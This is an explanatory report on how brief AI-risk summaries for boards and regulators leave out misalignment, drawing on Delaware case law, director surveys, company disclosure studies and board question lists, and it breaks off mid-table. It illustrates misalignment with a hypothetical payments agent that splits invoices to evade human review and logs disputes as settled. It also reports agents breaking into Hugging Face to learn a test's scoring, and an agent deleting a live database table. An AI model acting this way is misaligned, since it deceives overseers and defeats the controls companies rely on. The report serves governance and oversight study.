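# How short summaries of AI risk for boards and regulators affect which AI failures get prevented

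## Why boards and regulators get a short version of AI risk, and what it can leave out

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) answer to boards of directors, which appoint the chief executive and oversee how executives run the business, and to regulators, which enforce the laws that apply to it. Neither group operates the AI systems, and few of their members ever read an engineer's test report. Instead, they get a short framing, which reduces AI risk to a few questions, categories or scores. It can be a list of questions for directors to ask management, or a risk matrix (also called a heat map), a coloured grid that rates each risk by bands of likelihood and severity. It can also be a single number, like the value at risk (VaR) that banks report, which is the loss a bank expects not to exceed over a stated period, with a stated probability such as 95%.

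Every short account of AI risk omits something, and many omissions do no harm. The worry is that these accounts tend to leave out misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what its designers or users intend, for example by gaming the measure that guides its training or by deceiving them. If so, companies may put their effort into preventing other failures. But they may already prevent misalignment well enough without having a word for it, through the checks that any business applies to its staff and software.

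A company can face the problem as a developer, which builds AI models, or as a deployer, which uses them in its own operations or products. Either may run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out many-step tasks with little human input.

### The readers and their time

Directors of public companies spend an average of 242 hours a year on board duties, according to a survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024). That is about six working weeks for everything from the accounts to the chief executive's pay. EY (2026) reports that the total has since grown, partly because directors have to understand how AI is affecting their businesses. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes boards as part-time bodies that meet periodically and rely heavily on the information management presents.

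Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 65% of 132 board members surveyed by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) put AI among the top five business issues on their agendas, ahead of the economy and cybersecurity. But Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and senior executives, found that only 26% discuss AI at every board meeting. In more than 40% of organisations, the subject comes up rarely or only when management raises it. The true figure for regular discussion could be higher, because some respondents may have left committee meetings out of their answers. Even when boards discuss AI, they may not discuss how it can fail. Protiviti found that among companies with the most AI experience, boardroom discussion had moved away from risk and governance and towards strategy and business results.

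Many boards also lack AI expertise. Of roughly 600 US directors who answered PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% think their boards need stronger AI skills. PwC also asked directors to pick up to three AI risks that worry them most. The top answer, at 69%, was cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property, followed by large investments without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgment (35%). The third worry is about people's judgment rather than misaligned systems, although people who trust a system too much might fail to notice that it is misaligned.

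It is therefore sensible to ask for a short summary. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, Henderson and Smith say that directors cannot keep up with a growing agenda by adding meetings, and advise them to have management maintain a "board-appropriate summary" of how the company uses AI. The executives who write that summary usually work from a shorter version of what their own staff know. The board may then shorten it again. In *How boards are using AI today*, Cooper and Morrison (2026) found that boards experimenting with AI tools use them to summarise their materials, among other things.

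Regulators, by contrast, have limited access to information. Companies submit some technical documents to them, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unmitigated?* that neither regulators nor researchers can see how a company identifies and handles AI risks internally. Public statements are one of the few other sources of evidence. In the United States, these include risk factors, the passages in securities filings that warn investors about what could harm the company. Saeri and colleagues count an acknowledgement wherever a company publicly recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant to it, whether or not it describes a response. An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence about practice, because a company may name a risk without acting on it or manage one without mentioning it publicly.

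### What directors must find out, and what companies must disclose

Most large US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide how much a director has to know. The leading case concerned Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid out about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system the board considers adequate. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgment. Directors who did not know of the wrongdoing would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying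 to set up a reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

Directors can do what the law asks and still receive a reassuring sentence about a failure already under way. Allen thought the Caremark directors would very probably have won, and he approved a modest settlement, but the system he found adequate had not warned them. In February 1993 the board's ethics committee received a report in which the outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. The committee ordered a full review of compliance policies anyway. Eighteen months after the auditor's report, a grand jury indicted the company over payments of more than $1.1 million to one doctor, which had allegedly begun in 1986.

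The duty gained force in 2019. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a lethal listeria outbreak. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the complaint's allegations that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and that the company had no procedure for bringing food-safety concerns to the directors. The complaint also alleged that managers saw warning signs of contamination but didn't report them to the board, and that what they did report was one-sided. Courts take such allegations as true at that early stage, so the ruling decided only that they were enough for the case to proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations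 on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls food safety a "mission critical" issue. The law review note *Marchand v. Barnhill’s Impact on the Duty of Oversight* attributes the result partly to Blue Bell having a single line of business that was heavily regulated.

For AI, these cases mean that a board needs a working channel for bad news, but they do not specify what the board should ask. A quarterly slide with four AI questions could satisfy the duty even if none of them covered misalignment, and Delaware's corporation statute separately protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. Allen also tied liability to losses from breaking the law, and it is not in itself illegal for an AI system to game its targets. A developer whose only product is an AI model resembles Blue Bell more than a retailer with a chatbot does, but only if the developer's product is also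 heavily regulated.

Disclosure to investors depends on a different test, which is whether the information is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) it added that judging an uncertain event means weighing its probability against the size of its effect. If the two are simply multiplied, a 10% chance of losing $500 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion both come to $50 million. But someone has to estimate the probability. For a failure with no record of past losses, a company's lawyers and engineers can defend very different figures, and the board's summary will often contain only one of them.

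### Misalignment beside error, bias and misuse

Suppose a manufacturer runs an AI agent that checks and pays supplier invoices. A human reviews payments above $10,000. The finance team judges the agent by the share of invoices it clears within a day.

The agent would make an ordinary error if it misread a blurred scan and paid $7,100 on a bill for $1,100. It would show bias if it held up bills from suppliers with foreign names more often than others with the same paperwork, because past reviewers did so. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, as when a clerk has the agent produce convincing invoices from a supplier that does not exist.

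In a case of misalignment, the agent splits a supplier's disputed $24,000 bill into three payments of $8,000, none of which needs review, and records the dispute as settled. This improves the finance team's measure. The agent has read the invoice correctly, and nobody told it to act this way.

One could object that this is a design error because the team chose a bad measure. That is partly right, and the border is not sharp, but the remedies differ in practice. Better scanning fixes a misreading, whereas an agent that reads invoices more accurately may split them just as often, or more cleverly. The definition is met if the agent's behaviour runs against what the finance team intended, so nobody has to settle whether the agent wants anything.

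If a clerk spots the third payment before the bank releases it, the company has had a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the team tries to withdraw the agent's access and cannot, this is loss of control, which means people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Many laws and policies use that phrase for severe misalignment. Boardroom writing also uses "misalignment" in another sense. The consultancy BCG, for instance, uses it for disagreement between a chief executive and the board over AI strategy, so a search for the word in old board papers may turn up nothing about how AI systems behave.

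### How a summary can lose the split invoices

Suppose staff tested the agent on 200 disputed invoices and it split the payment in 4 of them. Their memo to the head of finance reports this and warns that they cannot tell how often the agent does it in daily work, because the live records show split payments as normal ones and staff found the 4 splits only by checking each case by hand.

The simplest way for a summary to lose this finding is to leave it out. The board's slide lists data leaks, wrong payments and unfair treatment of suppliers as the three AI risks. All three are real, but even a director who reads the slide carefully has no reason to ask about splitting.

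A writer can also merge the finding into a broader category, which does no harm if one remedy works for everything in that category. The slide now has a line for "payment errors and unintended outcomes", at 2% of test cases and within tolerance. The figure is right, but the head of finance sees an accuracy problem and buys better scanning software. Published advice to boards contains categories about as broad. Henderson and Smith suggest asking whether management has robust ways to mitigate "AI-generated errors, bias and unintended consequences", and a manager could answer honestly by describing accuracy checks alone. The same question also mentions red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and that might well reveal the splits.

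Finally, a summary can name a risk but leave out the uncertainty about it. The slide lists misalignment on its own line as "2%, low". That figure comes from 4 cases in 200, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. If the company handles 10,000 disputed invoices a year, that means about 50 to 500 splits. Even this range assumes that the agent behaves in daily work as it did in the test, which the staff said they could not confirm. A summary can also overstate a risk, as when one odd test result becomes a red square on a risk matrix and draws money from better-known dangers.

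Some of these losses are harder to catch than others. A reader with a good checklist can spot a missing topic, but noticing that a summary wrongly combines different failures takes some knowledge of which remedies work for which failures. A director who sees "misalignment: low" has little reason to suspect that anything is missing, and would need the original memo to find out what.

### From the question to the failure prevented

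The wording of a slide matters only if overseers' questions affect what the company pays attention to, that attention affects where it puts money and staff, and those resources determine which failures it prevents. At the manufacturer, a director might ask, "Could the agent raise its score by getting round our checks?" Someone would then look into it, the company would budget for auditing payments by hand, and the audit would stop the splits. This account is plausible but could be wrong. Engineers may fix the problem before any director hears of it, or the question may lead only to a paragraph in the next board pack.

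Outsiders can see some parts of this chain better than others. Lists of questions are often public, while board minutes are normally private, though shareholder suits can make them public, as happened at Blue Bell and later at Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Budgets and staffing for AI testing are mostly internal. Prevention, the last step, is the hardest to observe because a prevented failure leaves no trace. Researchers can count incidents and near misses, but the count may fall because fewer things went wrong or because fewer people reported them.

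Surveys provide only limited evidence here. Protiviti found that AI is on the agenda of every board meeting in 63% of organisations that perceive high returns from it, against 13% of those that perceive low returns. Board attention may have improved the returns, or good returns may have made boards more willing to discuss AI. In the same survey, 56% of the organisations most advanced in AI named concerns about managing its risks as a main obstacle, compared with 20% of beginners, which may be a sign that attention can come from experience, with little influence from any list of risks.

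Better evidence for the chain as a whole comes from greenhouse gas reporting. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to state their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. The reporting requirement changed what companies did, and the comparison with peers makes coincidence less likely. The effect may not carry over to misalignment, because nobody has a unit for it comparable to tonnes of emissions. Managers also already know which fuels cause their company's emissions.

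### Why misalignment might fare worse than other risks

Shortening a report weakens its coverage of all rare or technical risks. There are three reasons to suspect that this affects misalignment more than the others, though each is a hypothesis that evidence could disprove.

One possible explanation for why short summaries neglect misalignment is that it has few past losses to count. A risk manager ranking dangers starts with the past losses from each. Data leaks and fraud have long records of fines and losses, but Saeri and colleagues note that many AI risks have no base rates, meaning no record of how often they happen, and that AI systems change so quickly that past incidents predict future harm poorly. This applies to other AI risks as well as misalignment, so if it is the whole explanation, short summaries should neglect every AI risk without a loss history to about the same degree.

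Another possible reason is that no department is already responsible for misalignment. The security team handles data leaks and the lawyers handle discrimination, and each has a budget to defend and a reason to want its risk on the slide. Responsibility for AI in general is spread out. When Protiviti asked who is accountable for the success of AI projects, respondents could name several executives, and 63% named the chief executive, 41% the head of information or technology, 35% the chief operating officer and 33% the finance chief. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* finds that many companies are still working out who is responsible for AI oversight and how problems reach the top. Brad Jayne, a consultant quoted in Fortune (2026), blames the split on executive teams that have never worked well together and thinks AI has merely exposed it. None of this evidence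 is about misalignment specifically. Some developers have teams working on misalignment, and if the hypothesis is right, their boards should hear more about it than the boards of deployers do.

The last is that signs of misalignment can look like good performance. Managers at Blue Bell allegedly had warnings and failed to pass them on, but those at the imaginary manufacturer would have none to pass on, because the splits show up as faster clearance. This seems the strongest of the three, since it would mislead even a board with plenty of time and a reporting system that worked as designed.

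But it is hardly new. Allen's 1996 list of corporate disasters included Kidder, Peabody, a securities firm that lost heavily through a highly paid trader's phantom trades. The trader's results had presumably looked excellent until someone checked them. Auditors have long known to look for bills split to stay under an approval limit. A rule that adds up all payments to one supplier over a month would stop both the clerk and the agent, and could be written by someone who knew nothing about misalignment. How well such controls work on an AI system depends on whether it gets around rules in ways that people already do. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects an audit is a harder case than one that splits invoices, because the company's usual method of checking would then produce the false reassurance.

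## Finding what is usually left out: the evidence from company risk reports

Outsiders can rarely read board papers, but they can check which AI risks companies name in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues did this for 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledge that AI systems can discriminate, and two acknowledge that they can be misaligned.

Managers write both published reports and board slides for readers outside the technical teams, so a risk that is missing from one may well be missing from the other. The two can still differ, because a company can tell its directors things it would not tell investors.

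### Counting acknowledgements at 200 companies

The study comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covers the 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and company policies. In June 2026 they emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

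A program searched the documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking" (gaming the measure that guides a system's training), and pulled out 7,085 passages. A language model labelled the risks in each passage. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. On a test sample, the model agreed with the human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk more often than the coders agreed with each other.

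The labels come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds. Misalignment has its own entry, which mentions reward hacking and deception, so this list, unlike many shorter ones, has a place to record misalignment when a company names it.

Most companies acknowledge few risks of any kind. The 100 largest acknowledge an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, and 32 of them acknowledge none. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. Five risks make up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity, which in practice often means copyright. None of the 100 companies from the lower ranks acknowledge misalignment, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 as a whole is only 0.2%, with an upper limit of about 3%.

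Only two of the companies acknowledge misalignment: IBM and Alphabet, which owns Google. In one line of the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy for its most capable models, Google wrote that protecting against systems that act against humans "may require additional Framework components", meaning the policy might not yet cover this risk. IBM's guide to AI agents goes further and lists ways an agent's actions can be misaligned, such as applying a learned goal in the wrong situation or using deceptive tactics to reach it.

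The two companies that acknowledge misalignment are both among the 13 in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models. Eleven of those 13 (85%) acknowledge discrimination, compared with two (15%) for misalignment. If every kind of company were equally likely to acknowledge misalignment, the chance that both would be in this group would be less than 2%. This fits the idea that companies with staff working on misalignment are more likely to mention it. But the 13 developers also mention more risks overall, 8.1 on average, so some of the difference may arise because they write more about AI.

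The 15% figure is weak evidence about the companies at the forefront of AI. It covers only 13 companies, so one more acknowledgement would raise it to 23%. The 13 include Apple, Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile, and the researchers class building general-purpose models as the main AI role of only three: Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither had listed its shares, though Anthropic has since filed a share prospectus. The researchers also left out model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual models, because they wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would therefore count as not acknowledging it.

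Some passages about misalignment may also have been given other labels. Salesforce warns that an automated system could send emails that no sales manager has reviewed or approved, which the researchers labelled as loss of human agency. Hilton warns in its annual report of "unintended consequences" from AI, but its examples are inaccurate and misleading content, so the researchers labelled the passage as false information. In another document, IBM says that bad training data can produce a model that does not behave according to the intended values, which they labelled as a lack of capability or robustness. A more lenient coder might count a few of these passages as misalignment, but it would take dozens of such changes for misalignment to match discrimination.

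### Where experts place misalignment

Companies might leave misalignment out because it matters less than the risks they name. To check, Saeri and colleagues compared their counts with expert ratings from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior.

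*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the ratings. It surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about the same 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and 125 claimed expertise in misalignment. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. "Severe" harm starts at roughly 100 deaths or $100 million in losses. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

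The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, the five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Misalignment was not among these five, or among the five risks that the experts most often chose as a top concern.

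Misalignment's exact rank depends on which levels of harm are counted. The experts gave it a 39% chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, which puts it 14th of the 23 risks with usable ratings, almost exactly level with discrimination. It looks worse on catastrophic harm alone. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with cost-effective safeguards, 8 percentage points lower than without them. This implies a chance of about 17% without safeguards, compared with 12.8% for false information, one of the five risks with the highest average severity.

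The experts' written reasons help explain this pattern. One described a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database while working on a larger task, a mistake that might cost a small company a few thousand dollars. Another expected many narrow systems, each optimizing for a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause a lot of limited damage. A third thought that by 2030 a misaligned system could sustain a sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that its misalignment could well go undetected. An average combines these views, and a company thinking only of cases like the first may see no reason to warn anyone.

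The way the list divides risks probably also lowers misalignment's rank. Its entry for dangerous capabilities, which had the joint highest average severity, covers mass harm from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". An expert who worried about a misaligned system launching cyberattacks could have put that harm under either misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

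These probabilities are opinions and are probably high. Saeri and colleagues note in the Delphi study that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Even with safeguards, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. People who have to spread points over five boxes may put a few in each, whatever the question. Estimates of catastrophe by 2030 from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35%, although some tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

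The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages. The experts rated discrimination and misalignment by the same method, so any general tendency to exaggerate should affect both. They thought the two were about equally likely to cause severe or worse harm, yet twenty times as many of the largest companies acknowledge discrimination as acknowledge misalignment. The table gives the figures for all 24 risks. The first two columns of numbers come from Saeri and colleagues' count, and the last comes from the Delphi study's ratings, which assume no new safeguards.

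| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it | Share of the 13 developers among them | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 46% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 69% | 37% |
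| Lack of transparency | 19% | 23% | 32% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| False information | 16% | 46% | 52% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 54% | 40% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 69% | 44% |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 54% | 29% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 23% | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 23% | 35% |
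| Unequal performance across groups | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 8% | 47% |
| **Misalignment** | **2%** | **15%** | **39%** |
| Multi-agent risks (AI systems interacting badly) | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agree on basic facts) | 0% | 0% | 45% |
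| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| AI welfare (treatment of possibly sentient AI) | 0% | 0% | no usable rating |

Across the whole list, severity and acknowledgement show no clear correlation. Saeri and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). With only 23 risks, the interval is wide enough to allow for a weak positive link or a moderate negative one. The result fits poorly with the idea that companies mostly name the risks that experts consider worst.

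### Whether a retailer should mention it

The experts were rating harm to the whole world, so a company does not have to match their ranking. A supermarket chain could reasonably argue that misalignment is a problem for whoever built the model, and that its own report should cover the risks it can do something about.

The experts partly agree. On a five-point scale of responsibility for addressing misalignment, they gave general-purpose developers 4.9 on average, their joint highest score for any risk, and deployers 3.8. But they rated the sector that includes retail, transport and utilities as more vulnerable to misalignment (a median of 4 out of 5) than to discrimination (3). Of the eight companies from that sector in the top 100, four acknowledge discrimination and none acknowledges misalignment.

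Eight companies are too few to prove much, and the experts may have been thinking of power grids and delivery fleets when they rated the sector. A shop that uses AI only to recommend products can probably leave misalignment out of its report without misleading anyone. The omission is harder to justify for a shop whose AI agents order stock and pay suppliers. It is also hard to justify for the 21 banks and insurers in the top 100, none of which mentions misalignment even though their sector got the top rating of 5 for vulnerability to it.

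Vulnerability seems to have some influence on what companies report. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point of vulnerability is associated with a 7.4 percentage point rise in the chance that a company acknowledges a risk. But companies in sectors that the experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Responsibility had no visible influence. Developers can hardly deny responsibility for misalignment, yet 11 of the 13 don't mention it.

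### Why companies name cyberattacks

Weapons and cyberattacks are the main exception to the pattern. The experts rated them among the most severe risks, and 35 of the 100 largest companies acknowledge them. This raises the question of why companies that can report one severe risk don't report the others.

The MIT category covers the use of AI to build cyber weapons, design biological or nuclear weapons, or cause mass harm. It includes statements from companies that describe themselves as targets. PepsiCo acknowledges that generative AI may help attackers improve existing malware or create new kinds, and T-Mobile expects attackers to use AI to get past its security controls and hide the evidence. The category also includes statements from developers such as Google and Microsoft, which discuss the possibility that their own models could help an attacker.

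So the experts rated a category that includes engineered pandemics, while many companies acknowledged the part of it that could disable their computers. The pattern is clearest among the 25 companies in mining, construction and manufacturing other than electronics and chemicals, of which five acknowledge weapons and cyberattacks and only one acknowledges discrimination. An oil company or a drinks maker has little reason to think its own AI will produce a weapon, but it may already face attacks from hackers.

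Cyberattacks are also easier to report because companies have a record of losses from them and a department responsible for them, both of which may be lacking for misalignment. US public companies must already describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, so they can add AI in a sentence. Companies can also cite past cases of fraud. Blackstone, an investment firm, reports that people impersonating the firm or its staff have in some cases gained access to confidential data.

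The lack of a record of past losses could largely explain why so few companies mention misalignment. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues name four risks on which the experts disagreed more because there are no past frequencies to go on: AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. Between zero and four of the 100 largest companies acknowledge each of them. This suggests that companies neglect unfamiliar risks in general, not just misalignment. But the lack of a record cannot be the full explanation, because only four companies acknowledge the risk that a system works worse for some groups than for others, which researchers can readily measure.

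Saeri and colleagues suggest another reason, that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm everyone else. This fits power centralization and competitive dynamics well, since no company in the top 100 mentions either. It fits misalignment less well, because the agent that splits invoices to get round a review limit harms the company that runs it. Companies also admit that their own AI may be defective. Of the 100 largest, 18 acknowledge that it may be unreliable and 16 that it may produce false information. Few say that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal.

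Annual reports make up only 223 of the 539 documents. They exist to warn investors about material risks, which is a good reason to leave speculative harms out of them. The other documents include statements of AI principles, ethics policies and sustainability reports, where companies are free to discuss risks that would never affect the share price. Even in these documents, companies discuss discrimination far more than misalignment.

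### Ten categories with no place for misalignment

Annual reports are useful evidence because they appear every year in much the same form, so researchers can follow changes over time. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, applied a language model to 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and was 66.4% in the 339 reports they had from 2026.

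Most of these mentions contain little information. The researchers graded each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Boilerplate, such as a statement that AI is evolving quickly and may affect the business, could appear unchanged in almost any company's report. A moderate passage names an area of risk but does not explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were graded substantive on AI risk, or about one in ten of those that mentioned it.

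That figure is somewhat harsh, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received. A report with two vague warnings and one detailed account of a failing system would count as vague, even though the detailed account might be enough for a director who wants to know what could go wrong.

Only seven reports in the whole collection describe a specific past incident that AI caused. Either AI has done little harm that British companies consider worth reporting, or the companies do not report it. The method may also have missed some cases. In a test sample of 474 passages, the model wrongly flagged 40 as harm, so the researchers checked every flagged passage by hand to remove false alarms. But the sample contained no real case of harm, so the researchers could not measure how often the model overlooks one.

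The results cannot show how many companies mention misalignment, because the study has no category for it. Jaworski and Sutton sorted risks into ten types: strategic and competitive, cybersecurity, operational and technical, regulatory, reputational and ethical, third-party, information integrity, workforce, environmental, and national security. A warning about an agent that games its targets would probably count as operational and technical, which 24.2% of the 2025 reports mention. That category presumably also includes system outages and inaccurate outputs. A regulator reading these results could see that companies worry about AI malfunctions but could not tell whether any had considered misalignment.

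To check whether their categories missed anything, the researchers had a model label 100 passages about AI risk in its own words. It labeled 96 of them, using 107 different labels. After the researchers grouped these by hand into broad themes, none fell outside the ten categories. But a test of this size can easily miss something rare. If one passage in a hundred were about misalignment, there would be a 38% chance of finding none in a sample of 96. Even if one did turn up, grouping the labels into broad themes could have hidden it.

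Merging a finding into a broader category can hide it in studies of summaries, just as it can on a board slide. Researchers who sort risks into 24 categories can find that almost nobody mentions misalignment, which they couldn't detect with only ten.

US studies show a similar rise in attention. Among the large US companies in the S&P 500, the share disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the Conference Board. The UK figure is lower partly because it includes many small companies, which disclose AI risks much less often. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 US filings in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*. According to Jaworski and Sutton's summary of that work, mentions of AI risk grew steeply, but what companies said about reducing the risks stayed generic. Saeri and colleagues report that the risks companies discussed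 were mainly legal and competitive.

The amount of disclosure has grown much faster than its detail. A board or regulator that tracks only how many companies mention AI risk would see a big improvement since 2023, but could not tell whether companies had become better at describing how their systems could fail.

Official reporting forms do not necessarily solve this. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began, has a voluntary framework in which organisations describe how they manage AI risk. Its second version, from May 2026, has more structured questions than the first and explicitly covers AI agents. But it lacks questions about which AI risks an organisation faces and which safeguard addresses which risk, as Saeri and colleagues point out, so a company could complete the form without naming any AI risks.

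### What silence says about practice

None of these studies examines a company's internal practices. A manufacturer might limit what its AI agents can spend, log everything they do, and audit a sample of payments by hand without publishing anything about it.

Some of the evidence supports the more generous reading. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 report at least one measure to reduce AI risk, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledge any of the 24 risks. But Saeri and colleagues could rarely tell which risk a measure was for. They had planned to match measures to risks but gave up, partly because the companies provided too little detail and partly because the researchers' own draft categories of measures were hard to tell apart. "Human oversight", for example, could mean a person who checks every payment or one who glances at a weekly total, and only the first would likely catch an agent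 that splits its invoices.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a risk they take seriously. Few discuss AI risks in detail, so one that did might attract criticism and get little credit for its honesty. Saeri and colleagues want regulators to set a common list of risks for large companies to report, plus others that depend on a company's sector and role. For now, the 2% figure is better evidence of what companies consider normal to say than of what they do. This still matters for board summaries, because writers tend to copy what is normal, and anyone who uses other companies' reports as a model will probably leave out misalignment.

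The figures may also be out of date. A quarter of the MIT documents date from 2024 or earlier, and all predate July 2026. That month, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to the independent evaluator METR. Publicity can change company reports quickly. In Jaworski and Sutton's data, the share of reports mentioning AI risk tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. Annual reports published in 2027 could show a similar jump for misalignment, but in a study with the same ten categories, it would appear as a rise in operational or cybersecurity risk.

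## Checking a list of board questions for gaps

Directors can ask about a risk before managers raise it. Directors' associations, law firms and consultancies publish lists of AI questions for boards, but a board that relies on one of these lists won't ask about the risks it leaves out. Whoever prepares the board's papers can check the list for gaps before the board uses it.

### How to check a list

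For each question on the list, the checker writes down the shortest truthful and complete answer a manager could give. If that answer contains no information about misalignment, the question doesn't cover misalignment, even if it is useful in other ways.

One example is the manufacturer whose agent splits disputed invoices to stay under the $10,000 review limit. If a director asks how accurately the agent reads invoices, the head of finance can give a high figure without mentioning the splits. If the director asks which payments the agent can make without approval, the answer has to include everything up to $10,000, and an alert director may wonder what happens to larger bills. If the director asks whether the agent has ever bypassed a control, the answer has to include the 4 splits that staff found in their test.

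The checker gives each question one of three codes. A question names misalignment if it describes an AI system acting against what people intend, whatever term it uses. It reveals misalignment indirectly if a complete answer has to cover what AI systems can do without a person's approval, what they have done that nobody intended, or how people would notice and stop an unintended action. Every other question misses it.

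The checker reads each question with its explanation and follow-up questions, but ignores examples, because anyone who copies the list into a board paper will probably leave them out. Repeated questions count once. Ideally, a second person codes the list without seeing the first person's codes.

The last step is to test the list on real failures. The checker picks one and works out what a truthful answer to each question would have been a month before it happened.

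### What six lists cover

The six lists below come from five organisations. *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026), a tool for the NACD's handbook on cyber risk, has 25 questions, including two repeats. *Stop Hallucinating* (Solway and Flynn, 2026), written for the law firm Bennett Jones, sets out 30 issues and ends with a seven-point checklist. The table lists the checklist separately because a busy board might use only that.

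Two lists come from consultancies. Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* includes follow-ups and metrics for each of its eight questions. McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* records a panel held with the NACD, where Manjula Talreja, a director of several technology companies, suggested four questions. The sixth list, from another law firm, responds to the Hugging Face break-in. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* gives five questions that regulators, insurers and boards are likely to ask once an investigation starts.

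No second coder has checked this report's coding, so differences of one or two items mean little. The sample also has no lists from a government cyber agency or a directors' institute outside the United States, and those lists might do better or worse.

| List | Items | Name misalignment | Reveal it indirectly | Miss it | Subjects of the items that name or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touhill, for the NACD | 23 | 0 | 1 | 22 | Limits on what AI agents can access |
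| Solway and Flynn, full list | 30 | 1 | 4 | 25 | "Ethical misalignment"; harmful autonomous actions; human review of high-stakes decisions; incident response; weak operational controls |
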